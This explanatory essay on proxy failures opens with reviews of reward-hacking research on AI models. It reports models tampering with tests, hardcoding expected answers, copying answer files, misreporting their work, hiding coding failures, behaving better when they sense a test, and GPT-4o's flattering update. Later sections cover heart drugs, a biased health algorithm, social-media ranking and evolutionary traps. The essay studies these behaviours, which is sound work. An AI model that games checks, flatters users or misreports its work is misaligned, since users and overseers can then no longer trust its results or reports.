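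Wu and Tang tested whether a shortage of honest reward causes the return to hacking. When they replaced the hard problems with easy ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly to the end. Llama still solved fewer problems than Phi-4-mini and went back to hacking. They also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training step, and both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower. The second test is less informative because the limit applied only to honest solutions, which directly favoured hacking.

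Easier problems may keep a model from tampering only if it has not yet found a reliable exploit. Tampering that always works earns a reward of 3.5, and honest attempts can match that only if they never fail. Making the problems easier would therefore give a model that has already learned such an exploit little incentive to stop using it.

The benchmark results are easier to reconcile if hacking depends on a model's capability relative to the difficulty of the task. Models should then hack less as they improve on the same tasks, as Anthropic's reasoning models did in Gabor and colleagues' tests, and more when the tasks get harder, as all 13 models did in Thaman's.

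Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied difficulty more systematically in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They planted shortcuts in text-based games, such as a hidden file containing the answer, so that a program could detect automatically when a model used one. In three puzzles with five levels of difficulty, most of the five models they tested hacked more as the puzzles got harder. But across all 21 games and 12 models, capability predicted hacking poorly. The correlation between a model's hacking rate and how often it won without hacking was about 0.33, and it dropped to about 0.08 without the weakest model.

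Gabor and colleagues' problems include nine whose tests wrongly reject some valid answers, so an honest solution may have little chance of passing. All three commercial coding agents they tested wrote the expected answers directly into their programs far more often on these nine than on ordinary problems. OpenAI's Codex did so on four of the nine, compared with 0.7 per cent of ordinary problems, although it had the highest rate of honest success on the ordinary ones. Anthropic's Claude Code did so on three of the nine and Google's Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few to rank the agents.

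Models also take shortcuts on tasks they could have done honestly. In one of Thaman's tasks, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps, where an honest solution would have taken about eight. When Thaman removed the file, o3 solved the task properly. Across all the models, stricter checks and tighter access to files cut hacking from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while task success barely changed. Models take these shortcuts because they are less work, and greater capability would remove that reason only if it made honest work as easy as the shortcut.

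Wu and Tang's result also concerns what training reinforces, whereas the benchmarks test finished models. Linking the two requires also assuming that a model carries habits from training into use. Roth and colleagues found a related persistence within a single session of ten word games, in which a model that had used the planted shortcut once almost always used it again.

A fairer comparison would choose tasks for each model so that all the models could solve theirs honestly about equally often. None of these benchmarks does this, so they leave open whether a stronger model hacks more or less than a weaker one when both are at the limit of their abilities.

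### Capability, training and detection

Tasks that no model can solve remove one source of confusion, because greater skill cannot make honest success more likely. Developers report such results in *system cards*, the documents they publish about new models' abilities and risks. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described it as the company's most capable model so far. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of that card, gives these hacking rates on impossible tasks, in per cent:

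| Tasks and instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| Coding, with an instruction not to hack | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Using a computer | 24.0 | 13.3 |
| Using a computer, with an instruction not to hack | 31.6 | 3.8 |

The stronger model hacked less in every case and responded far better to the instruction. On computer tasks, its predecessor had hacked more often when given the instruction than without it. Since neither model could succeed honestly, training against hacking is a likely explanation for the improvement. Greater capability may still have contributed, because a stronger model may be better at recognising and reporting that a task is impossible.

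OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra also reports an improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The flags aren't specific to reward hacking, so they are only indirect evidence about it.

Differences between developers can be far larger than these improvements. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports on an independent tracker from the safety company Gray Swan, which tests models in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8 per cent of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Lower capability may explain part of this difference, since Flash models are Google's lighter line. But the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that training matters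 too.

A benchmark's reported hacking rate also depends on the share of exploits its checks catch. If a model hacks on 20 per cent of tasks and the checks catch nine cases in ten, the reported rate is 18 per cent. If its successor hacks on 30 per cent of tasks but the checks catch only half the cases, the reported rate falls to 15 per cent. Thaman reviewed 50 runs that the automatic checks had passed and found no missed exploits. With a sample of that size, up to about 6 per cent of such runs could still have contained one, which is more than the reported hacking rate for eight of the 13 models. Roth and colleagues can be certain of detecting the shortcuts they planted, but their count leaves out any others a model might find.

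A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the lowest cheating rate on an unfinished benchmark, at about 10 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for the next lowest, Claude Opus 5.5. Capability had meanwhile increased. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, judged the related Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

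Then peralice added one line to the prompt of an environment in which Fable 5.2 did cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. These results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, a low cheating rate on an obvious test is weaker evidence about Fable 5.2 than it would be about Fable 5.1.

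Anthropic's own audits also found more awareness of testing in its newest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card. In 43 per cent of that model's audit transcripts, internal signals indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice it made, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little or no information about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the measured rates for the effect of awareness.

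A model that takes fewer shortcuts does not necessarily report its work more honestly. When a grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions, peralice at first thought the grader was wrong, because the model's descriptions of its work sounded legitimate. But the numbers in those descriptions differed from the ones in the code. peralice's overall impression was that Fable 5.2 makes false claims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

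GPT-6.2 Astra raises similar doubts, despite its 0.8 per cent rate on Gray Swan's tracker. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a news report that OpenAI's own tests found it twice as likely to hide coding failures, but Owen doesn't say which model it was compared with. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks it is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

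## Proxies in use in medicine, online platforms and AI assistants

In most of the experiments so far, researchers could compute the target or a stand-in for it, such as a gold reward or a hidden test. Outside the laboratory, people use a proxy because the target is slow, expensive or hard to measure, and they discover a gap between the two only if someone measures the target separately. How much they learn depends on the kind of evidence they collect. Randomly assigning people to a treatment can show whether acting on the proxy changed the target. Comparing the proxy with the target at one moment can show how large the gap is, but usually not how it arose. A company's account of its own mistake shows which signals it trusted, but not the separate effects of changes it made at the same time. Field cases are also poor evidence of how often proxies fail, because people mostly investigate and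 publish the failures.

### Heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

After a heart attack, some people have frequent premature heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These beats are a risk factor for sudden death. The *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial explains that drugs could suppress them, but nobody knew whether that would save lives. The trial tested whether improving the proxy, the regularity of the heartbeat, would improve the target, survival.

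Doctors first gave each patient a drug openly to see whether it worked on the premature beats. Only patients who responded entered the randomised comparison, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a trial register entry. So the drugs had already succeeded on the proxy in everyone whose survival the trial compared. In April 1989 the investigators stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count after an average of ten months: 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. That is 8.3 per cent against 3.5 per cent. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* breaks the deaths down by cause:

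| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |

Most of the extra deaths were of the kind the drugs were supposed to prevent. The third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until August 1991, when the investigators stopped that part early too because of excess deaths.

A *surrogate endpoint* is a marker that doctors use in place of the outcome they care about. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. The paper gives three possible causes. The treatment may harm patients by a route that doesn't pass through the surrogate.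 Some other factor may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in some patients and affect the outcome in different ones.

The first two can work together. Suppose 1,000 people have had heart attacks, and half of them have large scars on the heart. Of the 500 with large scars, 400 have frequent premature beats and 50 will die within a year. Of the 500 with small scars, 100 have frequent beats and 10 will die. Suppose also that the beats do no harm, so people with equally large scars face the same risk whether or not they have frequent beats. Among the 500 people with frequent beats, 42 will die, or 8.4 per cent. Among the other 500, 18 will die, or 3.6 per cent. Frequent beats are therefore a good warning sign. But if all 1,000 people take a drug that abolishes the beats, their scars remain and 60 still die. If the drug also triggers a fatal rhythm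 in 3 per cent of those who would have lived, the total rises to about 88, even though the drug has abolished the frequent beats.

A common cause can explain why suppressing the beats failed to help, but the trial's excess deaths point to direct harm from the drugs. A drug that only suppressed harmless beats would have left the two groups with similar death rates. The third route is less likely because the trial had selected patients whose beats the drugs suppressed. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the result especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of arrhythmic death. That moderate risk meant the drugs had fewer deaths to prevent, so a smaller harm could outweigh any benefit.

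Premature beats were useful for identifying patients in danger, but they were a poor proxy for judging a treatment from the start. The environment had not changed, and doctors were choosing among only three drugs, so they were not searching very hard. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is a causal Goodhart effect, because the drugs changed the measure without improving what it was supposed to indicate.

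Some surrogates do work. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives the example of blood pressure. Trials had provided ample evidence that lowering high blood pressure reduces heart attacks and strokes, so trials of a new drug only had to show that it lowered blood pressure. Even so, the evidence came from existing treatments, and a new drug could have a harmful effect that they lacked. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* lists a more recent failure, the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which regulators approved because it lowered blood glucose. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* points out that a marker can predict a patient's outcome even when a treatment's effect on the marker doesn't predict its effect on the outcome.

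### Health costs as a measure of need

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so many systems use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software used cost as a proxy for need, predicting each patient's medical costs for the coming year. Patients in the top 3 per cent of predicted costs qualified automatically, and doctors were prompted to consider anyone in the top 45 per cent.

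Cost is a sensible proxy on average, because sicker people need and receive more care. The predictions were accurate for both Black and White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients' care went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients' care $34,059. But at the same score, Black patients were sicker, with higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. At the threshold for automatic entry, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

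The gap arose because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss possible causes, including barriers such as transport and work, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. A model that predicted cost perfectly would reproduce this difference in spending, so better prediction could not have closed the gap.

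To see how much the choice of proxy mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same information and changed only what each one predicted. These are the results for the 3 per cent of patients that each model ranked highest, in per cent:

| Model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
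| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

The models look fairly similar at finding expensive or ill patients, but the last selects nearly twice as many Black patients as the first. Someone comparing only overall accuracy could easily have thought the choice didn't matter.

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year that the software was meant to predict, which no model could know in advance, so the 26.7 per cent is a better guide to what a different proxy could achieve in practice. A count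 of diagnosed conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, since people who see doctors less often probably have more undiagnosed illness.

Doctors corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the Black share to 26.9 per cent.

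This proxy was poor from the start. Nobody was gaming it, and the disparity in health appeared across the range of scores, not just at the extreme, where selection is strongest. The remedy was therefore simply to change what the algorithm predicted. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. At equal scores, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients fell from 48,772 to 7,758 (84 per cent).

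### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies rank posts by predicting *engagement*, meaning what a user will do with a post. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. If the target is to show people what they want to see, engagement is an imperfect proxy, because people tend to spend time on things that interest them but also stop to look at things that annoy them.

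Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the ranking algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the posts together and asked, among other things, whether the user wanted to see posts like each one. The table gives the difference between the ranked posts and the newest ones, in standard deviations:

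| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Post attacks the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |

A difference of 0.06 is tiny. If ratings followed a bell curve, a ranked post would be rated higher than one of the newest posts about 52 times in 100, and a ranked political post about 45 times in 100. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so the proxy clearly rose, while users' stated preferences hardly changed overall and fell for political posts.

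Because each user rated both sets of posts at the same time, a change in the environment cannot explain the difference. Ranking by engagement produced it, so this is a case of optimising a proxy that was already incomplete. But the study compared only two feeds, so it doesn't show whether milder ranking would have pleased users more. It also relied on paid online volunteers who were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Over a longer period, the environment may also change as people learn to write the kind of post that the algorithm promotes. This would affect the newest posts too, so the comparison would understate the effect of ranking.

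People's stated preferences are also an imperfect measure. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the ten posts each user rated highest out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out posts from the other political side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. If the target includes healthy public debate as well as user satisfaction, this feed improves satisfaction but may harm debate. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts avoided most of this problem, though the simulation is only a rough guide to what a platform could do because it had so few posts to choose from.

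Northwestern University (2026) reports a field experiment that changed people's feeds for two months. It compared three versions: one based on engagement, one in chronological order, and one that made very frequent posters and toxic posts less prominent. The data included about 20 million posts and weekly surveys of participants. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. At least some of the hostility in an engagement-based feed is therefore not needed to make the feed enjoyable.

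Companies may have little reason to switch from engagement to another measure. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) notes that most of their revenue comes from advertising, which depends on people viewing and clicking on adverts. Engagement tracks advertising revenue much better than it tracks users' wishes, so whether it counts as a failed proxy depends on whether the target is the company's or the users'.

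### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

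OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means an answer went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

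Each change had looked beneficial by itself. An invented example shows how they could still cause a problem together. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. With all the weight on the main signal, the candid answer wins by 8 to 6. Two changes then each move 20 per cent of the total weight to user feedback. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, by 7.4 to 6.6, so testing them separately would reveal no problem. Together they put the flattering answer ahead, by 7.2 to 6.8.

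Before the release, OpenAI had the following evidence:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was a weak check for flattery because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same kind of data had gone into the reward, so flattery could raise both. The expert testers judged the model's behaviour directly against what OpenAI wanted, and theirs was the only check that found a problem.

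In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and paying too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. An answer that pleases someone today may serve them badly over a month, and an immediate rating cannot measure that later effect.

The flattery most likely came from optimising the model on a changed mixture of rewards. The environment had also changed. OpenAI says people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, which made flattery more dangerous but probably didn't cause it. OpenAI counted 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a short release could reach a great many people.

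OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company published no experiment that removed one change at a time. It also did not publish a figure for how much more sycophantic the model had become, so the size of the gap is unknown. OpenAI's admission that good test results had outweighed the testers' doubts is more reliable than its explanation of the cause, because the company knew first-hand why it made the decision and had little to gain from saying so.

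### More code, but fewer extra releases

Software developers record their work in *commits*, small bundles of changes with a short description. They propose finished changes in a *pull request*, which other developers review, and from time to time they publish a numbered *release* for people to use. When people typed all the code themselves, a large number of commits was a fair sign that a release would follow. AI tools have made code much easier to write, but they haven't made review and release easier to the same extent.

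Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the result among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They distinguished autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, from agents that work under a developer's supervision and agents that work alone. These are the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, in per cent:

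| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 |

The researchers estimate that the tools together raised commits by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. The commit figure includes agents that work alone, but the release figure doesn't, because they could not measure those agents' effect on releases. Without those agents, the rise in commits is 140 per cent, still much larger than the rise in releases.

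Demirer and colleagues explain it by the human work needed at each stage. In their model, if output at one stage is multiplied by A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

(0.75 · A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Demirer and colleagues chose the formula's numbers to fit the autocomplete results. For 228 per cent more lines of code (A = 3.28), the formula gives 54 per cent more files. Applying it again at each later stage brings the increase down to 9 per cent for releases, close to the 10 per cent they measured. However large A becomes, output at the next stage can rise by no more than 59 per cent, because the same number of people have to check the code. The model was fitted to the same data, so the close match is only modest support for the explanation. Demirer and colleagues also call the model highly stylised.

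The developers were not assigned tools at random, and they may adopt one just as they start a busy period. To check this, the researchers looked at two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but commits showed a lasting rise of about 23 per cent after developers adopted Docker, which packages software to run on different machines. Even if that whole rise reflects busier developers, it is far smaller than the 109 per cent rise for supervised agents.

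A release is also only a proxy, since someone has to use the software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings for each month's new apps in their first three months did not grow, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them.

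A changed environment best explains this case. Code became easier to produce, but reviewing and publishing it did not. Some employers may reward commits, but there is no sign in the study that developers were inflating the count, and commits did not become smaller after adoption. Releases also rose, so the proxy still partly tracks its target. But a given number of commits now represents less finished software than it used to, so anyone who estimates AI's benefits from coding activity will overstate them.

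#### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Review is one of the stages where extra code can get stuck, and a smaller study examined it using AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. This widely used benchmark gives AI agents real problems from open-source projects and marks their solutions with automated tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of three of those projects to review 296 AI-written solutions as if deciding whether to accept them. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each one.

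Reviewers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so that a model with 34 per cent of its solutions accepted would score 50. On average, acceptance rates were 35 percentage points below benchmark scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

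Some rejected solutions were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the problem. The tests never covered all of these faults, so they were an incomplete proxy from the start. They probably worked better for human contributors, who usually know that a reviewer will read their code and write it accordingly. Agents trained or selected to pass tests have less reason to meet a reviewer's other standards, so optimisation may have widened the gap between passing the tests and being accepted, but METR did not test that. It also did not look for the deliberate shortcuts that are counted in reward-hacking benchmarks.

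The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which a human developer would normally do, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what they can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better. Acceptance seemed to be improving more slowly than test scores, by about 10 points a year, but this difference was not statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best when released.

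Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that the tests in a pull request may be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change rather than every valid solution. METR found little of this in its own sample. When maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems, they found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. On this benchmark, at least, the test errors mostly made the agents look better than they were.

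## Animals and people in environments that changed

Doctors, hospitals and companies chose the proxies in the last section, but natural selection produced the ones animals use. Suppose a bird has to choose where to settle in spring before it can tell how many insects there will be to feed its chicks. It can see how green the leaves are. If greener places usually have more insects, birds that prefer them raise more chicks, and the preference spreads. Greenness is a *cue*, a feature of the surroundings that animals respond to because it was linked to survival or reproduction in the past.

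An *evolutionary trap* occurs when a cue that once guided an animal well leads it to harm after its environment changes. For example, if someone sprays a wood with insecticide, the leaves stay green but the insects die, so an animal that uses green leaves to find insects may settle where there is little food. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* attributes such traps to sudden changes that people make. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, give the example of newly hatched sea turtles. At night the hatchlings find the sea by heading for the light of the open horizon, so lights on beachfront buildings can lead them inland, where they are unlikely to survive.

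### Mayflies on dry roads

Adult mayflies live briefly and normally lay their eggs on water. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, studied six species that emerged from a creek near Budapest and laid eggs on the road beside it. A female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and none of those laid on asphalt survive.

Kriska and colleagues suspected that the mayflies were responding to polarised light. Light reflected from water or from smooth, dark asphalt vibrates mostly horizontally. To test this, they laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted the mayflies that landed on a ten-centimetre square in 30 seconds. Over 14 counts on one evening, 530 landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil, so shininess alone was not enough. Darkness alone was not enough either, because on another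 evening a matt black cloth attracted one mayfly while the black plastic attracted 241. A slightly shiny black cloth, which polarised light weakly, attracted an intermediate number. The surfaces were equally warm, so temperature could not explain the difference.

In *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (2015), Szaz, Horvath and colleagues tested the effect of polarisation more directly by placing two equally bright light sources above the Danube. The horizontally polarised one attracted 5 to 10 times as many mayflies as the unpolarised one. They also watched a bridge where females were flying upstream, as they do before laying to make up for the downstream drift of eggs and larvae. Many flew up to the bridge's lamps and laid their eggs on the road below. Dead mayflies and eggs eventually covered the asphalt in a layer several centimetres thick,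 and the surface no longer polarised the light. Females kept landing there under the lamps, so brightness must have attracted them too.

### Cues that lost their meaning and cues that people exaggerated

A cue can stay the same while the place it marks gets worse, as with the green leaves in the sprayed wood. Animals then can't tell the bad place from a good one, so they settle in both equally readily. Robertson and Hutto call this an *equal-preference trap*. In a *severe trap*, animals prefer the bad place, often because it presents the cue more strongly than any natural place does. Biologists call an exaggerated cue like this a *supernormal stimulus*.

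| What changed | What the animals do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The place is worse, but looks as attractive as before | Settle in good and bad places alike | Longspurs, a kind of songbird, nest as readily among a non-native plant, where predators take more nests |
| The cue is stronger, but the place is useless | Prefer the bad place | Dragonflies land on crude oil even when there is water nearby |
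| The cue is stronger and the place is worse | Prefer the bad place | Indigo buntings choose artificial forest edges, which also attract nest predators |

Bad sites do more harm when animals prefer them than when animals have no preference. If one site in ten is bad and the animals have no preference, about 10 per cent of them settle in bad sites. If they prefer the bad sites, those fill first, and with enough room every animal may end up in one.

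An exaggerated cue resembles the extremal kind of Goodhart effect. A preference for the most strongly polarised surface works well over the range that natural water produces, but some artificial surfaces exceed that range. According to Robertson et al. (2017), asphalt, solar panels and dark glass buildings can polarise a larger fraction of the light they reflect than water does, and insects lay eggs on them even when rivers and lakes are nearby. People have added options that score higher on the proxy than any that existed before, while the mayflies search no harder than their ancestors did.

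Robertson and Hutto consider the mayflies on asphalt one of the best-supported severe traps. But Kriska and colleagues compared landings on artificial surfaces with one another, not with landings on the creek. Their counts show clearly which cue attracts mayflies, but are less direct evidence that mayflies prefer a road to water.

Most reported traps have much weaker support. To demonstrate a trap, researchers have to show that animals like a habitat at least as much as the alternatives but survive or reproduce less well there. Robertson and Hutto found 45 papers that claimed to show a trap or had been cited as showing one. Only eight measured preference in a reasonable way. Many of the rest inferred it from population density, which can be misleading because dominant animals may push weaker ones into places that none of them prefer. Robertson and Hutto found that five papers met all the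 criteria, and they considered the evidence strong in only three. They concluded that traps must be rare, hard to detect, or both.

### How animals avoid or escape traps

Many animals never fall into the traps around them. National Geographic (2013) reports that Robertson and colleagues predict a trap is more likely to work if it closely resembles a cue that was reliable in the past, especially one that animals could not safely ignore. By the same reasoning, old responses can work well in new situations that resemble old ones. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) describes Australian bush rats that react more strongly to unfamiliar predators if they are closely related to predators the rats know.

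Learning helps less than one might expect, because an animal has to survive its mistake, notice the outcome and get another chance. A mayfly that lays all its eggs on a road gets no other chance. A frog that leaves a pond after laying may never find out that the pond dried up before its tadpoles could grow. Learning can also create a trap. Gannets learn to follow fishing boats for discarded fish, which are easy for the adults to get but poor food for their chicks. Each trip brings an immediate reward, so experience reinforces the habit.

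Natural selection can also remove a harmful response, but this may take a long time if the trap is mild, and a severe trap may kill off the population before it adapts. Suppose 5 per cent of females encounter a trap that destroys all their offspring, and one female in 1,000 has an inherited ability to avoid it. If daughters inherit their mother's response, avoiders need about 135 generations to make up half the population. If the trap catches half of the females, avoiders need only about ten generations, but the population has to survive heavy losses in the meantime. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015) found in a simulation that traps were most severe when they made up a large share of the available habitat, were very attractive and greatly reduced survival or reproduction.

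No reliable figure exists for how often populations adapt. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* describes natural selection as often unlikely to keep up with rapid human-caused change. Artificial light at night is a useful test because it affects so many species. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks under artificial light at night* finds abundant evidence that it alters behaviour and ecosystems but little evidence so far of evolution in response. *Coping with light pollution in urban environments* similarly finds limited evidence of genetic adaptation to cities in general.

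Spindle ermine moths seem to have adapted to artificial light, as those from brightly lit cities have reportedly evolved a weaker tendency to fly towards lamps. Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths*, link this to a change in the moths' wings, so they may have become less mobile rather than better at ignoring lamps. Published cases also can't be used to estimate the rate of adaptation, because biologists may never notice a population that adapts quickly.

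### Butterflies that adapted and then died out

Adapting to a changed environment can leave a population dependent on the change. Singer and Parmesan (2018), in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource*, followed a population of Edith's checkerspot butterflies in a Nevada meadow for over 30 years. The butterflies originally laid their eggs on *Collinsia*, a small native plant that often withered before the caterpillars finished growing. Cattle ranching brought in a European plantain that stayed green longer. The caterpillars grew about 18 per cent more slowly on plantain, but more of them survived.

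In 1982 about 7 per cent of tested females preferred to lay eggs on plantain. By 1990 about half did, and in 2005 and 2007 every tested female did. Offspring inherited the preference even when raised on *Collinsia*. The population had evolved quickly and successfully, and the cue was still accurate because plantain was the better plant.

In late 2005 new owners took over the meadow and cattle grazing stopped. Grass surrounded 96 per cent of the plantains, and places where the butterflies would have laid eggs became more than 7°C cooler. The researchers searched between 2008 and 2012 and found no butterflies. They attribute the extinction to the cooling, by analogy with other butterflies that need warmth. The population would probably have survived if some females had still laid eggs on *Collinsia*, which grew in drier ground that the grass did not cover. In 2013 and 2014 butterflies from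 elsewhere recolonised the meadow, and all nine groups of caterpillars the researchers found were on *Collinsia*.

Singer and Parmesan warned in 1993 that people could change how they managed the land faster than the butterflies could evolve. But using only *Collinsia* might not have saved the population either. After a severe frost in 1988, the survivors lived for several years in a small sheltered area where *Collinsia* did not grow. Continuing to use both plants would have protected the butterflies best, but selection favoured whichever plant was better at the time.

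### Status and children in nonindustrial societies

According to *Evolution of the polycrisis*, researchers mostly use "trap" for other animals and "mismatch" for people. The paper gives overconsumption of sugar as a human example. The pursuit of status is a less straightforward case. It is a mismatch only if people with higher status once tended to have more children and no longer do.

The best evidence on the first point comes from von Rueden and Jaeggi, who pooled 288 results from 46 studies of men. Some studies measured status directly, as political influence, and others used wealth, hunting skill or physical strength, which tend to bring status. Measures of reproductive success included how many wives, children and surviving children a man had. The average correlation between status and reproductive success was 0.19 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.31).

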